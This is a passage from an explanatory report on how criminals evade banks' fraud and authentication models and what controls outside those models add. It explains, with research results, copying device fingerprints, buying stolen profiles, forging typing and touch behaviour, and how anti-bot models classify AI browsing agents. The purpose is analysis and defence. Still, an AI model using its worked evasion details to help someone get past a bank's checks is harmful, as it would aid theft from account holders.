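Here p(x₁) is the share of all customers' logins that have this value, and p(x₁ | Ana) is the share of Ana's logins that have it. A value that is rare in general but usual for Ana lowers the score. The last factor compares how often Ana logs in with how likely attackers are to target her, and it equals 1 in this example.

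Suppose a thief with Ana's password logs in at three in the morning. The bank calculates a risk score by multiplying together a factor for the hour, the device and the network. That hour accounts for 1% of all logins and 0.5% of Ana's, so its factor is 2. Her laptop's settings appear in 1% of all logins and 80% of hers, so matching them gives a factor of 0.0125. Her internet provider appears in 3% of all logins and 60% of hers, so matching it gives 0.05. The thief's own laptop and network would give 20 and 10, because the bank has never seen Ana use them. The bank asks for a second check if the score is above 0.1.

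| Login with Ana's password | Device | Network | Hour | Score | Second check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief's own laptop and network | 20 | 10 | 2 | 400 | Yes |
| Copy of Ana's device only | 0.0125 | 10 | 2 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Copy of Ana's network only | 20 | 0.05 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Both copied | 0.0125 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.00125 | No |

The theft would be easier if Ana's laptop were unusual. If its settings appeared in only 0.1% of all logins, copying the device alone would lower the score to 0.025, and the thief wouldn't need to imitate her network.

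Wiefling and colleagues tested the model on 31.3 million logins by 3.3 million customers of the telecoms company Telenor. Genuine customers rarely faced a second check, even when the model was set to stop more than 99% of attackers who had the password and imitated part of the customer's usual login. A simpler model that checked only for exact matches was much more sensitive to its threshold, and a tiny change cut the share of attackers it stopped from 96% to 53%.

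Outsiders can't easily find out how well a company has set its threshold. Wiefling, Lo Iacono and Dürmuth (2020), in *Is This Really You?*, had to infer the rules of eight large online services from test logins because the services kept them secret. Makowski and Pöhn (2023), in *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited*, retested Google, Amazon and Facebook and found that several test cases rarely triggered a second check.

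### Copying the device

A browser fingerprint is a set of details that a website can read from a visitor's browser, such as the screen size, the installed fonts and the way the computer draws a test image. Together, these details often identify one device. But any website can read them, including a phishing site that imitates the bank.

*Phish in Sheep's Clothing* (Lin, Ilia and colleagues, 2022) examined 300 popular websites that collected fingerprints and offered a second check. Only 16 used fingerprints to recognise a customer's device, while the rest relied on cookies, small files that a site stores in the browser. The researchers copied one laptop's fingerprint to another and logged in to their own accounts with the correct password. Ten of the 16 sites treated the second laptop as the first.

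| How the site checked the network address | Sites | Sites fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5 | 5 |
| Loosely, for example by accepting any address in the same city | 5 | 5 |
| Accepted only addresses the customer had used before | 6 | 0 |

The strict address check determined whether the attack succeeded in this test, but it would also trigger a second check whenever a customer logged in from a hotel. Only two of the 16 sites were banks, and the attack succeeded against one of them. Some sites changed their checks during the six months of retesting, so these 2021 results are not a reliable guide to the same sites today.

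Lin and colleagues also looked at what real phishing sites collected. Of the sites whose scripts they could examine, 74% took fingerprints in the 2018–19 data and 91% did in the 2020–21 data. Most sites didn't collect everything the attack needs, but a growing number of those imitating certain financial institutions did.

### A market in stolen profiles

A thief can also buy a customer's profile. For *Impersonation-as-a-Service*, Campobasso and Allodi (2020) gained access to an invitation-only Russian market that offered about 262,000 profiles at an average price of $7.83. Malware on the victims' computers had collected passwords, cookies and browser details, and the market supplied software that reproduced them on the buyer's machine.

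The researchers bought no profiles, for ethical reasons, so they couldn't test how often one would get past a bank's checks. On average, a profile contained only 0.06 fingerprints taken directly from the victim's device. For most victims, the software would have had to reconstruct the fingerprint from other stolen data, and the result might not pass a strict check.

Campobasso and Allodi (2023), in *Know Your Cybercriminal*, estimated that a leading market for these profiles earned between $540,000 and $715,000 in 161 days.

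In April 2023, police closed Genesis Market, which had offered data from more than 1.5 million infected computers. Genesis sold device fingerprints, among other things, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Marketplace Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation, counted more than 100 arrests and 200 searches in 13 countries. The Record reported that Genesis's main competitor, Russian Market, immediately stopped listing newly stolen data. The pause doesn't seem to have lasted. Obvane, a security company, writes that activity there later rose by 670% as Genesis customers moved over, though it cites only unnamed reports.

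### Recognising how a customer types and moves

Behavioural biometrics add evidence of how the customer uses the device, which a list of fonts can't provide. A typing model measures how long each key stays down and how long the customer waits before pressing the next one. *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (2026) describes these timings as typical for a fixed phrase. Mouse models use the speed and curve of the pointer's path. On a phone, the screen records each swipe, and motion sensors record how the phone tilts and how it shakes slightly when a finger taps it.

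These habits are less distinctive than a face. *Continuous Behavioral Authentication via Multi-Expert BERT Log Analysis for Secure Data Sharing* (2026) cites an experiment with 59 phone users in which combined touch, movement and power-consumption data gave equal error rates of 6.1% to 6.9%. Such figures may be optimistic. *FETA* (2022) identifies six common flaws in tests of touch-based checks, including training a model on data from the same people who later play the attackers.

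### How much synthetic behaviour gets through?

Some models check whether the user is the account holder, while others check only whether the user is human. The newest experiments here test the second kind.

| Imitated signal | Test data | Question for the model | Imitations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse movement (2019) | 10 and 23 users | Is this the customer? | 26–70%; up to 92% with a well-chosen surrogate |
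| Typing rhythm (2026) | 13,000 human and 2,000 forged sessions | Is a person typing? | At least 99.8% |
| Touch and phone motion (2026) | 100 users, 20 of them kept for the final test | Is a person holding the phone? | 71% of gestures; 51–64% of whole sessions |

Tan, Iacovazzi and colleagues assumed in *Adversarial Attacks on Remote User Authentication Using Behavioural Mouse Dynamics* (2019) that malware had recorded the victim's mouse movements but that the attacker couldn't query the bank's model. They generated new movements from the recordings, or altered other people's movements until a surrogate model accepted them. The surrogate worked best when it was the same type of model as the target, which then accepted 59% to 92% of the altered movements.

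The lower success rates are weak evidence that imitation works, because the models were already poor at telling people apart. In one test, 26% of the simplest imitations passed, but the model had an equal error rate of 29%, so a stranger moving the mouse normally would have passed about as often.

Condrey (2026), in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, forged typing to get past programs that check whether a person typed an essay. One such program measures how irregular the rhythm is:

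δ = σ / μ

Here μ is the average time between keystrokes and σ is its standard deviation. Simple automated typing had an average δ of 0.15 and human typing 0.99, so a threshold of 0.27 separated them perfectly. Forged rhythms based on recordings of other people had average δ values between 0.58 and 0.88, and all passed that threshold. A threshold of 0.80 would have rejected 16% of genuine typists and still accepted 59% of the best forgeries.

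The 99.8% in the table is the result for five other classifiers, which used seven timing features but were trained only on human typing and the simple automated kind. We can infer little from it about typing checks that verify who is typing. For those, Condrey lists earlier attacks with success rates from 20% to just over 60%.

The touch experiment in *ActReal* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave the defender a better chance by training six detectors on the study's own synthetic gestures. The detectors were set to reject at most 5% of genuine gestures, and they still accepted 78% of the synthetic ones using touch data alone, 84% using motion data alone, and 71% using both. Giving the attacker five samples of the victim's own gestures raised the acceptance rate for synthetic motion only from 78% to 84%, presumably because the detectors weren't trying to recognise a particular person.

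The attack requires enough control of the phone's operating system to replace the sensor readings an app receives. Wang and colleagues also exclude banking apps from their claims, because banks check much more than touch and motion. Their results show that a bank shouldn't treat human-looking gestures as proof of a human, but they don't establish how often the attack would succeed at a bank.

### When the fraud comes from the customer's own device

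Malware on Ana's phone or computer doesn't need a copied profile because the device, network address and cookies are all genuine. In the earlier example, the login would score 0.00125. Campobasso and Allodi likewise note that a criminal can take over a session the victim has already opened on an infected computer. The strict address check that stopped Lin and colleagues' attack would not stop this malware.

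Behaviour is then one of the few login signals that can still look wrong. Ordinary automation software can tap a button without moving the phone, and its swipes tend to be straight and its taps very short. A thief who controls the device remotely also types with their own habits. But malware can record the customer's habits, as the mouse experiment assumed, and with enough control it can fake the missing phone movement. None of these experiments used real banking malware, so they don't show how many criminals do this.

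The payment itself may still reveal the thief. A €900 transfer to a new payee is just as unusual when it comes from Ana's own phone, so the bank shouldn't let a low login score cancel out a high payment score.

### AI agents that act for the customer

A customer may now ask an AI agent to shop or fill in forms in a web browser. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, recorded 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's Claude carried out web tasks. They gave the sessions to four models trained to distinguish humans from traditional bots. Three of the models labelled 30% to 39% of the sessions as human, while the fourth, XGBoost, labelled them all as bots.

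Adding "agent" as a third possible answer removed all the errors. Detection stayed perfect even when the agent replayed human pointer movements, because the automation software left out other events that a real mouse produces. However, the human data came from people solving visual puzzles, while the agent filled in forms and read web pages, so part of the perfect score may reflect the difference in tasks.

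Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, gave seven agents and 56 students the same tasks on a test website. Browser fingerprints were a weak way to tell the agents apart, since several shared the same one, but behaviour separated them well. Some agents pasted text instead of typing it, and some jumped straight to a button without moving the pointer across the page. The researchers' classifier detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's commercial bot detector caught one.

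Both studies test whether a bank could detect an agent, but a bank also needs to know who sent it. If Ana's agent runs on her laptop, the bank sees unfamiliar behaviour on a familiar device, as it would with malware. If the agent runs in a data centre, the device is unfamiliar too. Blocking every agent would turn away honest customers. Adding the agent's behaviour to Ana's profile would be worse, because a thief using the same product would then match her profile.

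Agents can identify themselves by signing their requests with a cryptographic key. Signing is voluntary, so a criminal's agent can leave its requests unsigned. A valid signature also shows only which agent sent the request, so the bank would need separate proof that Ana had authorised it. Neither study tested agents on a bank's website or measured how they affect a fraud model.

### What do the defences cost?

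A thief can use a customer's device fingerprint and cookies because they can be copied to another machine. The hardware-protected keys behind passkeys and device attestation are hard to copy, so they would stop a bought profile from working on the buyer's laptop. But malware on Ana's own phone may be able to use the keys while she is logged in. Condrey suggests that hardware could also seal the timing of keystrokes, which would expose forged rhythms but not a thief who types by hand.

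Continuous scoring keeps checking after the login, so an intruder needs more than one convincing gesture. In the *ActReal* tests, whole sessions of synthetic gestures passed less often than single gestures did, though more than half still got through. Continuous scoring also interrupts genuine customers. The typing check in *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* (2026) accepted 83.5% of genuine users when set to accept 5% of impostors. If 10,000 customers and 10 thieves logged in, it would challenge about 1,650 customers and catch nine or ten thieves, or fewer thieves if they imitated the customers' typing.

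A bank can also check whether signals agree, for example whether the phone moved when the finger touched the screen. This works well against cruder forgeries. The best of the other synthetic-gesture programs that Wang, Guo and colleagues tried got only 27% of its gestures past detectors that used both touch and motion data. But on two newer phones, the same detectors rejected up to 18% of genuine gestures, depending on the type of gesture.

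All these checks require the bank to collect data about people who have done nothing wrong. *Fingerprinting the Fingerprinters* (2020) points out that companies use browser fingerprints to prevent fraud and to track people across websites. Users can't see a fingerprint or switch it off, whereas they can delete a cookie. If browser makers restrict fingerprinting to protect privacy, banks will also lose some of the data they use to detect fraud.

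Wiefling and colleagues found that a service can delete older login records and still balance security and convenience well. They also tested replacing the network address with the time a signal takes to travel from the server to the customer's device and back. The service can use this time to estimate where the device is without storing its address, and a thief can't fake it just by routing the connection through Ana's city. The thief would need a device near hers, such as a neighbour's infected computer.

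## How much bank fraud works by deceiving models, and what do controls outside them add?

Suppose a thief gets €900 from Ana's account. The thief may have deceived the bank's models by copying her device and choosing an amount they accept. Or the thief may have deceived Ana by phoning her, pretending to work for her bank and persuading her to read out a one-time passcode. In both cases, the thief makes the payment. In authorised payment fraud, Ana sends the money herself, perhaps as a deposit on a flat that doesn't exist, so her face, voice and phone are all genuine.

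Some thefts succeed without deceiving a model. A thief who shops with a stolen card may get a low risk score by luck, as many of the risky payments in Ant International's live test did. Measuring how much fraud works by deceiving models would require a record of why each fraud got through, but official statistics mostly record who made the payment.

### What the official figures record

According to the banking industry's figures in UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in the UK in 2025. Of this, £703.4 million was unauthorised, meaning somebody other than the account holder made the payment, and £576.4 million was authorised. The table leaves out about £12 million of cheque fraud and minor kinds of card fraud.

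| Type of fraud | UK losses, 2025 | What the thief may have deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Remote purchases with stolen card details | £423.5m | The payment model, a customer who gave away a passcode, or nothing |
| Lost and stolen cards | £109.8m | The payment model, or nothing |
| Internet and mobile banking | £96.5m | Login and payment models, or the customer |
| Card accounts opened or taken over | £54.0m | Document, face or login checks, or an employee |
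| Telephone banking | £7.9m | The voice check, or an employee |
| Authorised payments | £576.4m | The customer |

UK losses to authorised fraud rose by 22% to £316 million in the first half of 2026, while losses to unauthorised fraud fell by 2% to £343.5 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

Some fraud categories are small enough to suggest a rough limit on losses from particular attacks. If cloned voices had caused every telephone-banking loss in 2025, they would still account for only 0.6% of the total. The true share could be higher, because a thief who gets past a voice check can use the call to reset a customer's app login, and the loss then counts as mobile banking fraud. Telephone-banking fraud fell to its lowest level on record. UK Finance credits voice checks with part of the fall, but also notes that customers use telephone banking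 less.

The categories can also hide the fact that a model was deceived. The man who opened 47 accounts at ABN AMRO used doctored selfies to deceive a face match, and other criminals then persuaded victims to pay into those accounts. In the UK figures, losses like these would count as authorised fraud, and the deceived face match would not appear.

European figures have the same gap. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) and the European Central Bank put payment fraud in the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, up from €3.5 billion in 2023. The 2024 total was about 0.002% of the value of all transactions. Their categories separate payments ordered by the fraudster from payments the customer was manipulated into making. Fraudsters ordered most fraudulent card payments, while manipulation was the main kind of transfer fraud in nearly every country (Cyprus Mail, 2025). Manipulation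 made up more than half of fraudulent transfers by value (Payment Expert, 2025).

So thieves didn't need to impersonate the customer for perhaps half of the money stolen by transfer, and nearly half of all UK losses. Models still let these payments through, but a model trained to recognise intruders may detect little wrong with a payment that Ana makes herself. For the remaining losses, the figures can't distinguish evasion attacks from stolen passcodes or from fraud that a model missed without being attacked.

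### Why deepfake reports and percentage increases don't fill the gap

In November 2024, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, issued an alert about deepfakes. FinCEN said financial institutions had reported more suspected deepfakes since 2023, often altered or generated identity documents, but it gave no count. It asked institutions to put a common label on such reports, which would allow them to be counted. The count would still include mistaken suspicions and omit deepfakes that nobody noticed.

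*UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that members of Cifas, a UK fraud-prevention organisation, recorded more than 220,000 cases in the first half of 2026, the most for any first half, and that account takeover and identity fraud drove the rise. But a thief can take over an account with a deepfake or with a password found in a data leak, so these counts don't show how many cases involved deceiving a model.

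Suppliers of fraud detection report a more dramatic rise. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin write that scam attempts at nine UK institutions rose by 62% in 2025. Confirmed cases of authorised fraud across the industry rose by 7%. Both can be true, since banks may have stopped most of the extra attempts, or BioCatch may have become better at spotting them. The suppliers also mention injected selfies but don't say how many. A percentage rise with no starting number, such as iProov's 783%, can't show whether an attack is common.

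The same foreword reports that malware and remote-access attacks have declined, and that criminals now exploit people's behaviour more than technical flaws. This fits the official figures, but the company making the claim sells behavioural analysis and so has a commercial interest in it.

Surveys have a different problem. Goldstein and Moschetta, in *How AI Is fuelling global cyber fraud*, report that 73% of leaders said that they or someone in their network had experienced cyber-enabled fraud in 2025. If each leader has 20 contacts, and 6% of people experience such fraud independently of each other, the expected share is:

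1 − 0.94²¹ ≈ 73%

The survey result is therefore compatible with fraud affecting only about one person in seventeen. The article also repeats INTERPOL's estimate that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional cybercrime, but even if that is right, AI-enhanced fraud could still be rare.

### The €95 million taken from Fideuram

In February 2026 the chairman of Fideuram, the private bank of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo group, received a WhatsApp message, apparently from the group's chief executive, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller who sounded like a senior partner at a well-known law firm then confirmed the request. The chairman told the finance department to make transfers totalling €95 million, mainly to China and Hong Kong, according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026).

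Reuters relies on two unnamed sources, who said the fraudsters had cloned the lawyer's voice with AI. Fideuram and Intesa declined to comment. *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), in il Giornale, gives the same account of the message, the voice and the sum. About €53 million came back and about €36 million is still missing. That leaves roughly €6 million unexplained, perhaps because the sources were rounding.

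This was in one sense an AI attack on a bank's defences, but the fraudsters deceived a person. Even a bank with a perfect voice check could lose money this way. In the published account, the call went to the chairman rather than to a customer phone line, so no speaker verification system or spoof detector checked the cloned voice.

The nearest UK category is CEO fraud, in which a criminal impersonates a senior executive to get an employee to pay. It cost victims £5.6 million in 2025, less than a tenth of what Fideuram's chairman sent abroad. One case as large as Fideuram's could turn a fall in the annual total into a sharp rise, so annual totals are a poor guide to the risk of a rare, very large fraud.

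### How far do real fraudsters adapt?

The experiments described earlier mostly gave attackers useful knowledge, such as a month of the victim's payments or a surrogate trained on similar records. A doctoral thesis by Lunghi (2025), who also led the work on FRAUD-RLA, compares these assumptions with card fraud. It uses real industrial data to model how fraudsters act based on what they can know, such as the stolen card's details and the payments already made with it.

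Lunghi found that fraudsters know little about the cards they steal. Some of the most common attacks from other fields worked poorly when applied to card fraud, because their designers had assumed a different kind of attacker. This is a good reason to doubt that a typical card thief could succeed as often as the attacks in the bank experiments.

The thesis doesn't rule out that thieves try to adapt. It allows earlier payments with a card to influence the next one, which fits the rapid card switching at Ant International. Lunghi also used the model of fraudsters to generate artificial frauds for training detectors. This worked about as well as other leading methods, so knowing more about how thieves behave didn't yet give banks a clear advantage.

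Remote-purchase fraud on UK cards now affects more cards than it did a decade ago but takes less from each. Thieves made fraudulent remote purchases on 1.44 million cards in 2016, with an average loss of £300, and on 3.20 million in 2025, with an average loss of £132. Total losses fell only slightly, from £432 million to £423.5 million. Thieves may be keeping amounts small to avoid detection, as in a mimicry attack. Banks may also be blocking cards sooner, which would lower the loss per card even if thieves changed nothing. UK Finance credits stronger authentication.

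Scams can also mislead a bank's model. Romance fraud in 2025 involved 61,501 payments in 6,335 cases, or 9.7 payments per case, and criminals usually asked for small amounts first. Investment scams often start small too. UK Finance points out that the early payments may not look unusual, which makes the larger ones harder to detect later. This resembles the gradual attack in the poisoning experiments, except that the customer makes all the payments. The criminals probably start small to win the victim's trust, and may never have thought about the bank's model.

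The optimal attackers in the experiments are therefore a useful worst case, but most people who steal from banks are not much like them.

### Controls that don't depend on a risk score

A bank can also use controls that work the same way however convincing the thief looks to a model.

| Control | Fraud it can stop | Fraud it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey | Stolen passwords and passcodes | Payments by a persuaded customer; malware on the customer's own device |
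| Confirmation tied to the payment | Changes to the amount or payee after approval | A false payee that the customer believes in |
| Payee-name check | An account number that belongs to somebody else | A payee who gives the account's real name |
| Delay or limit | Quick, large thefts | Patient scams made up of small payments |
| Call-back | Impersonation by phone or message | A customer who sincerely confirms the payment |
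| Second approver | A mistake by one employee | A story that both people accept |
| Data sharing | Repeated use of known accounts and cards | New accounts and cards |

### Passkeys and confirmation tied to the payment

UK banks report that criminals often trick customers into giving them one-time passcodes, then use the codes to add the victim's card to a digital wallet (UK Finance). A passkey removes the code, so the customer has nothing to read out to a caller. As in device attestation, Ana's phone signs a new random number with a secret key, but the signature also covers the address of the website she is visiting. If she is on a phishing site, the signature contains the wrong address and the bank rejects it.

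Logging in securely doesn't protect a payment that malware changes afterwards. The bank can therefore ask the phone to sign the payment itself:

signature = Sign(secret key; random number, amount, payee)

If Ana approves €900 to Ben and malware changes the payee to Carl, the signature no longer matches the order. EU rules already require the confirmation of a remote payment to be specific to its amount and payee, though a bank can comply without passkeys. The protection also depends on Ana's screen showing the true details and on her reading them.

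The EBA found that payments with strong authentication, which combines at least two independent proofs such as a phone and a fingerprint, generally had less fraud. The effect was clearest for cards. Card fraud was 17 times as high when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't require such authentication. This gap overstates the effect of authentication, because thieves can choose where to use a card and will prefer places with weaker checks. The effect was less clear for transfers, presumably because so many victims authenticate the payment themselves.

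In UK open banking, where a customer pays through another company's service, payments authenticated in a bank's app also have lower fraud than those authenticated in a browser, although app fraud is growing faster (Open Banking, 2026). App users may differ from browser users, so this comparison doesn't measure the benefit of the app. None of these figures isolates the effect of passkeys.

Strong authentication also depends partly on models, because EU rules let banks skip it for some payments they rate as low-risk, provided their overall fraud rates are low enough. A thief whose payment gets a low risk score may therefore never face the second check. The EBA notes that newer frauds often target exempt transactions. A bank can reduce this danger by refusing the exemption whenever a payment goes to a new payee, though this interrupts customers more often.

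### Checking the payee's name

Suppose Ana's builder emails her an invoice and a thief replaces the account number with Carl's. When Ana types in the builder's name, her bank compares it with the name on the account and warns her that they don't match. The check doesn't depend on whether the payment is typical of her.

UK Finance's figures are consistent with a real benefit. They separate frauds that redirect a payment meant for somebody else from frauds in which the victim intends to pay the criminal, who poses as, for example, a seller or an investment firm. Redirected payments fell from over half of losses from authorised payment fraud in 2020, or more than £210 million, to just under a quarter in 2025, or £139 million. Losses from frauds by the intended payee rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million.

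UK banks introduced name checks widely from 2020, but they also added warnings and improved detection in the same years. Criminals' preferences may have changed for other reasons too, so the figures can't show how much of the fall the name check caused. They do suggest that the check fails to stop some types of fraud. For example, a criminal who sells a non-existent holiday can give the victim the true name on a mule's account and say it is the property owner's. If some of the criminals who used to redirect payments now run investment scams instead, the check has shifted part of the fraud to another type rather than preventing it.

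Euro-area banks have had to offer a similar check since October 2025, a year that the latest EBA figures don't cover.

### Delays, limits and second opinions

A delay gives the customer time to think and the bank time to investigate. Since October 2024, UK law has let a bank hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. This control is only partly outside the models, because the bank's suspicion will often come from a model. A rule that holds every first payment above €500 for a day would work even if the thief had fooled the model, but it would also delay legitimate payments, such as Ana's deposit on a real flat.

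Fideuram quickly noticed irregularities and alerted banks and authorities abroad, but only about 56% of the money came back. The rest had passed through a network of accounts and into cryptocurrency (Reuters). If the bank had held the transfers until somebody checked them, it wouldn't have needed authorities in China and Portugal to help recover the money.

Payment limits work much better against quick thefts than against slow ones. The average payment in a romance fraud was about £640, so a daily limit of £1,000 would not block many of them. The average payment in an investment scam was about £3,900, which the same limit would spread over four days. That gives the victim some chance to change their mind, but it also delays legitimate large payments, such as buying a car.

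The best-measured human check is the UK's Banking Protocol, under which branch staff call the police if they suspect that a customer is being deceived. In 2025 they made 12,034 emergency calls. UK Finance estimates that the scheme prevented £58.8 million of losses that year, about £4,900 per call and equal to a tenth of the year's losses to authorised fraud. The estimate presumably assumes that the criminals would otherwise have received all the money. The scheme can't help someone who pays from home while on the phone with a scammer.

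In a call-back, an employee who receives an unusual request hangs up and rings the person on a number already on file. A cloned voice doesn't help a thief who never receives that call. If Fideuram's chairman had rung the chief executive on a known number, the fraud would probably have ended there. But a call-back fails if the thief has changed the number on file, and it often adds little against authorised fraud. If the bank rings Ana about her deposit, for example, she will truthfully say that she wants to pay it.

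A second approver helps only if the two people judge the request independently. The chance that a fraud gets past both is:

P(both) = P(first is deceived) × P(second approves, given that the first was deceived)

Suppose a good story deceives one employee in ten. If a second employee checks the request independently, the chance that both are deceived is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, but if the second always trusts the first, it remains 10%. At Fideuram, the bank's chairman really had sent the instruction to the finance department, so confirming this with him would have changed nothing. The department needed to check whether the chief executive had asked him to send it. There are no published measurements of how much fraud call-backs or second approvers prevent at banks.

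### Sharing data between banks

Information about a stolen payment is split between the sending bank, which knows the victim, and the receiving bank, which knows the mule. UK banks use a shared system to tell each other about stolen payments as soon as they open a case, which improves the chance of freezing the money before it moves on.

UK Finance's intelligence unit passed on more than 929,000 records from its members in 2025, with associated savings of £4.9 million. That is about £5 per record, and equivalent to 0.4% of the year's losses. The savings figure is surprisingly low, and may well leave out frauds that never happened because a bank closed a mule's account in time. Banks disrupted 12,438 mules during the year, according to the unit's data. The unit also returned 2.8 million stolen card numbers to the issuing banks so they could protect the cards.

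Phone companies and online platforms hold useful data too. UK mobile networks can send banks real-time signals that help identify a scam in progress. In one trial, sharing banks' intelligence with a large platform raised the platform's detection of fraudulent adverts by 30%, though UK Finance doesn't give the starting rate.

Banks that share lists of suspected money mules can spread mistakes. If one bank wrongly lists Ana as a mule because Carl once paid her, other banks may refuse her an account. A gang that keeps recruiting can also use new mules who aren't on any list yet.

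### Who pays when a fraud succeeds?

A bank has more reason to stop fraud if it bears the loss. Suppose it bears a share r of a fraudulent payment L, and stopping a genuine payment costs it f in staff time and annoyed customers. If the chance of fraud is p, stopping the payment is worthwhile for the bank when:

p · r · L > (1 − p) · f

which means when p > f / (rL + f). For a €900 payment and a cost of €5 per false alarm, the cut-offs are:

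| Share of the loss the bank bears | Stop the payment if the chance of fraud exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | never worthwhile |
| 15% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 1.1% |
| 100% | 0.55% |

UK banks fully refund customers in more than 98% of unauthorised fraud cases (UK Finance). They therefore already pay for nearly all the frauds in which a thief deceives a model and takes money from a customer's account. They owe the refund however the thief got in, so the rules give them little reason to find out whether anyone evaded a model. This may partly explain the missing statistics.

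Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse eligible individuals, very small businesses and charities for authorised fraud involving domestic transfers, normally up to £85,000. They can refuse customers who were grossly negligent. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. A bank that lets a criminal open an account with a doctored selfie may therefore have to pay half the reimbursement for money stolen through that account, which gives it a new reason to improve its identity checks.

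Banks reimbursed 88% of eligible losses in the first year. Across all authorised fraud, including international payments and larger companies, victims got back 61% of their losses in 2025 and 65% in the first half of 2026. In 2025, they got back 78% of losses to purchase scams but 48% of losses to investment scams.

It is less clear whether the rules reduced fraud. Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a legal blog, reports that an independent evaluation published by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator in July 2026 found net benefits and lower fraud losses in the rules' first year. The blog's headline puts the fall at £73 million. Yet total authorised losses rose by 19% in 2025 and by another 22% in the first half of 2026. The total covers more kinds of payment and a later period than the evaluation, and some investment scams that victims reported in 2025 began years before. Both findings could be right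 if fraud fell where the rules apply and grew elsewhere, or if it would have grown faster without them.

EU customers have much less protection when they make the payment themselves. The EBA reports that they bore about 85% of the €2.2 billion lost through fraudulent transfers in 2024, mainly because of scams. The 15% row in the table corresponds to this average. A bank bearing 15% of the loss could reasonably let through a payment with a 2% chance of fraud that a UK bank bearing half the loss would stop.

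That gap should narrow under a payment services regulation that EU negotiators provisionally agreed on in November 2025. Banks would have to refund customers deceived by someone impersonating their bank, and would be liable if they failed to put proper fraud prevention in place. Online platforms could owe banks compensation if they left up fraudulent content after a warning. The transition period runs beyond 2026, so the older rules on who pays still apply for now.

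UK banks want platforms to share the cost too. In the first half of 2026, 58% of authorised fraud cases started on online platforms and 16% on telecoms networks, with each accounting for a third of the losses (Business Quarter). UK Finance represents the banks, so it has an interest in this argument, but a bank's controls do come late if a scammer has spent three months befriending the victim on a dating site.

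### What do supervisors ask about attacks on models?

Supervisors mostly examine the controls around payments. PwC Legal expects that in 2026 they will look more closely at exemptions from strong authentication, cross-border controls, data quality, mule accounts and the treatment of scam victims. A bank could do well on all of these without testing its fraud model against attacks.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, comes closer. It requires financial firms selected by supervisors, generally the most important ones, to undergo a realistic simulated attack on their live systems at least every three years. The testers imitate known criminal groups and could include evasion attacks on a fraud model, but the law doesn't specifically require this, and testers who get in with a stolen password may not need to try it.

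The EU's AI Act does name adversarial examples and data poisoning in its robustness requirements for high-risk systems. Models that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, but that category excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The high-risk category for biometric identification likewise excludes systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be. The requirement to resist manipulated inputs therefore applies to the model that decides whether Ana gets a loan, but generally not to the models that check her selfie and her €900 payment.
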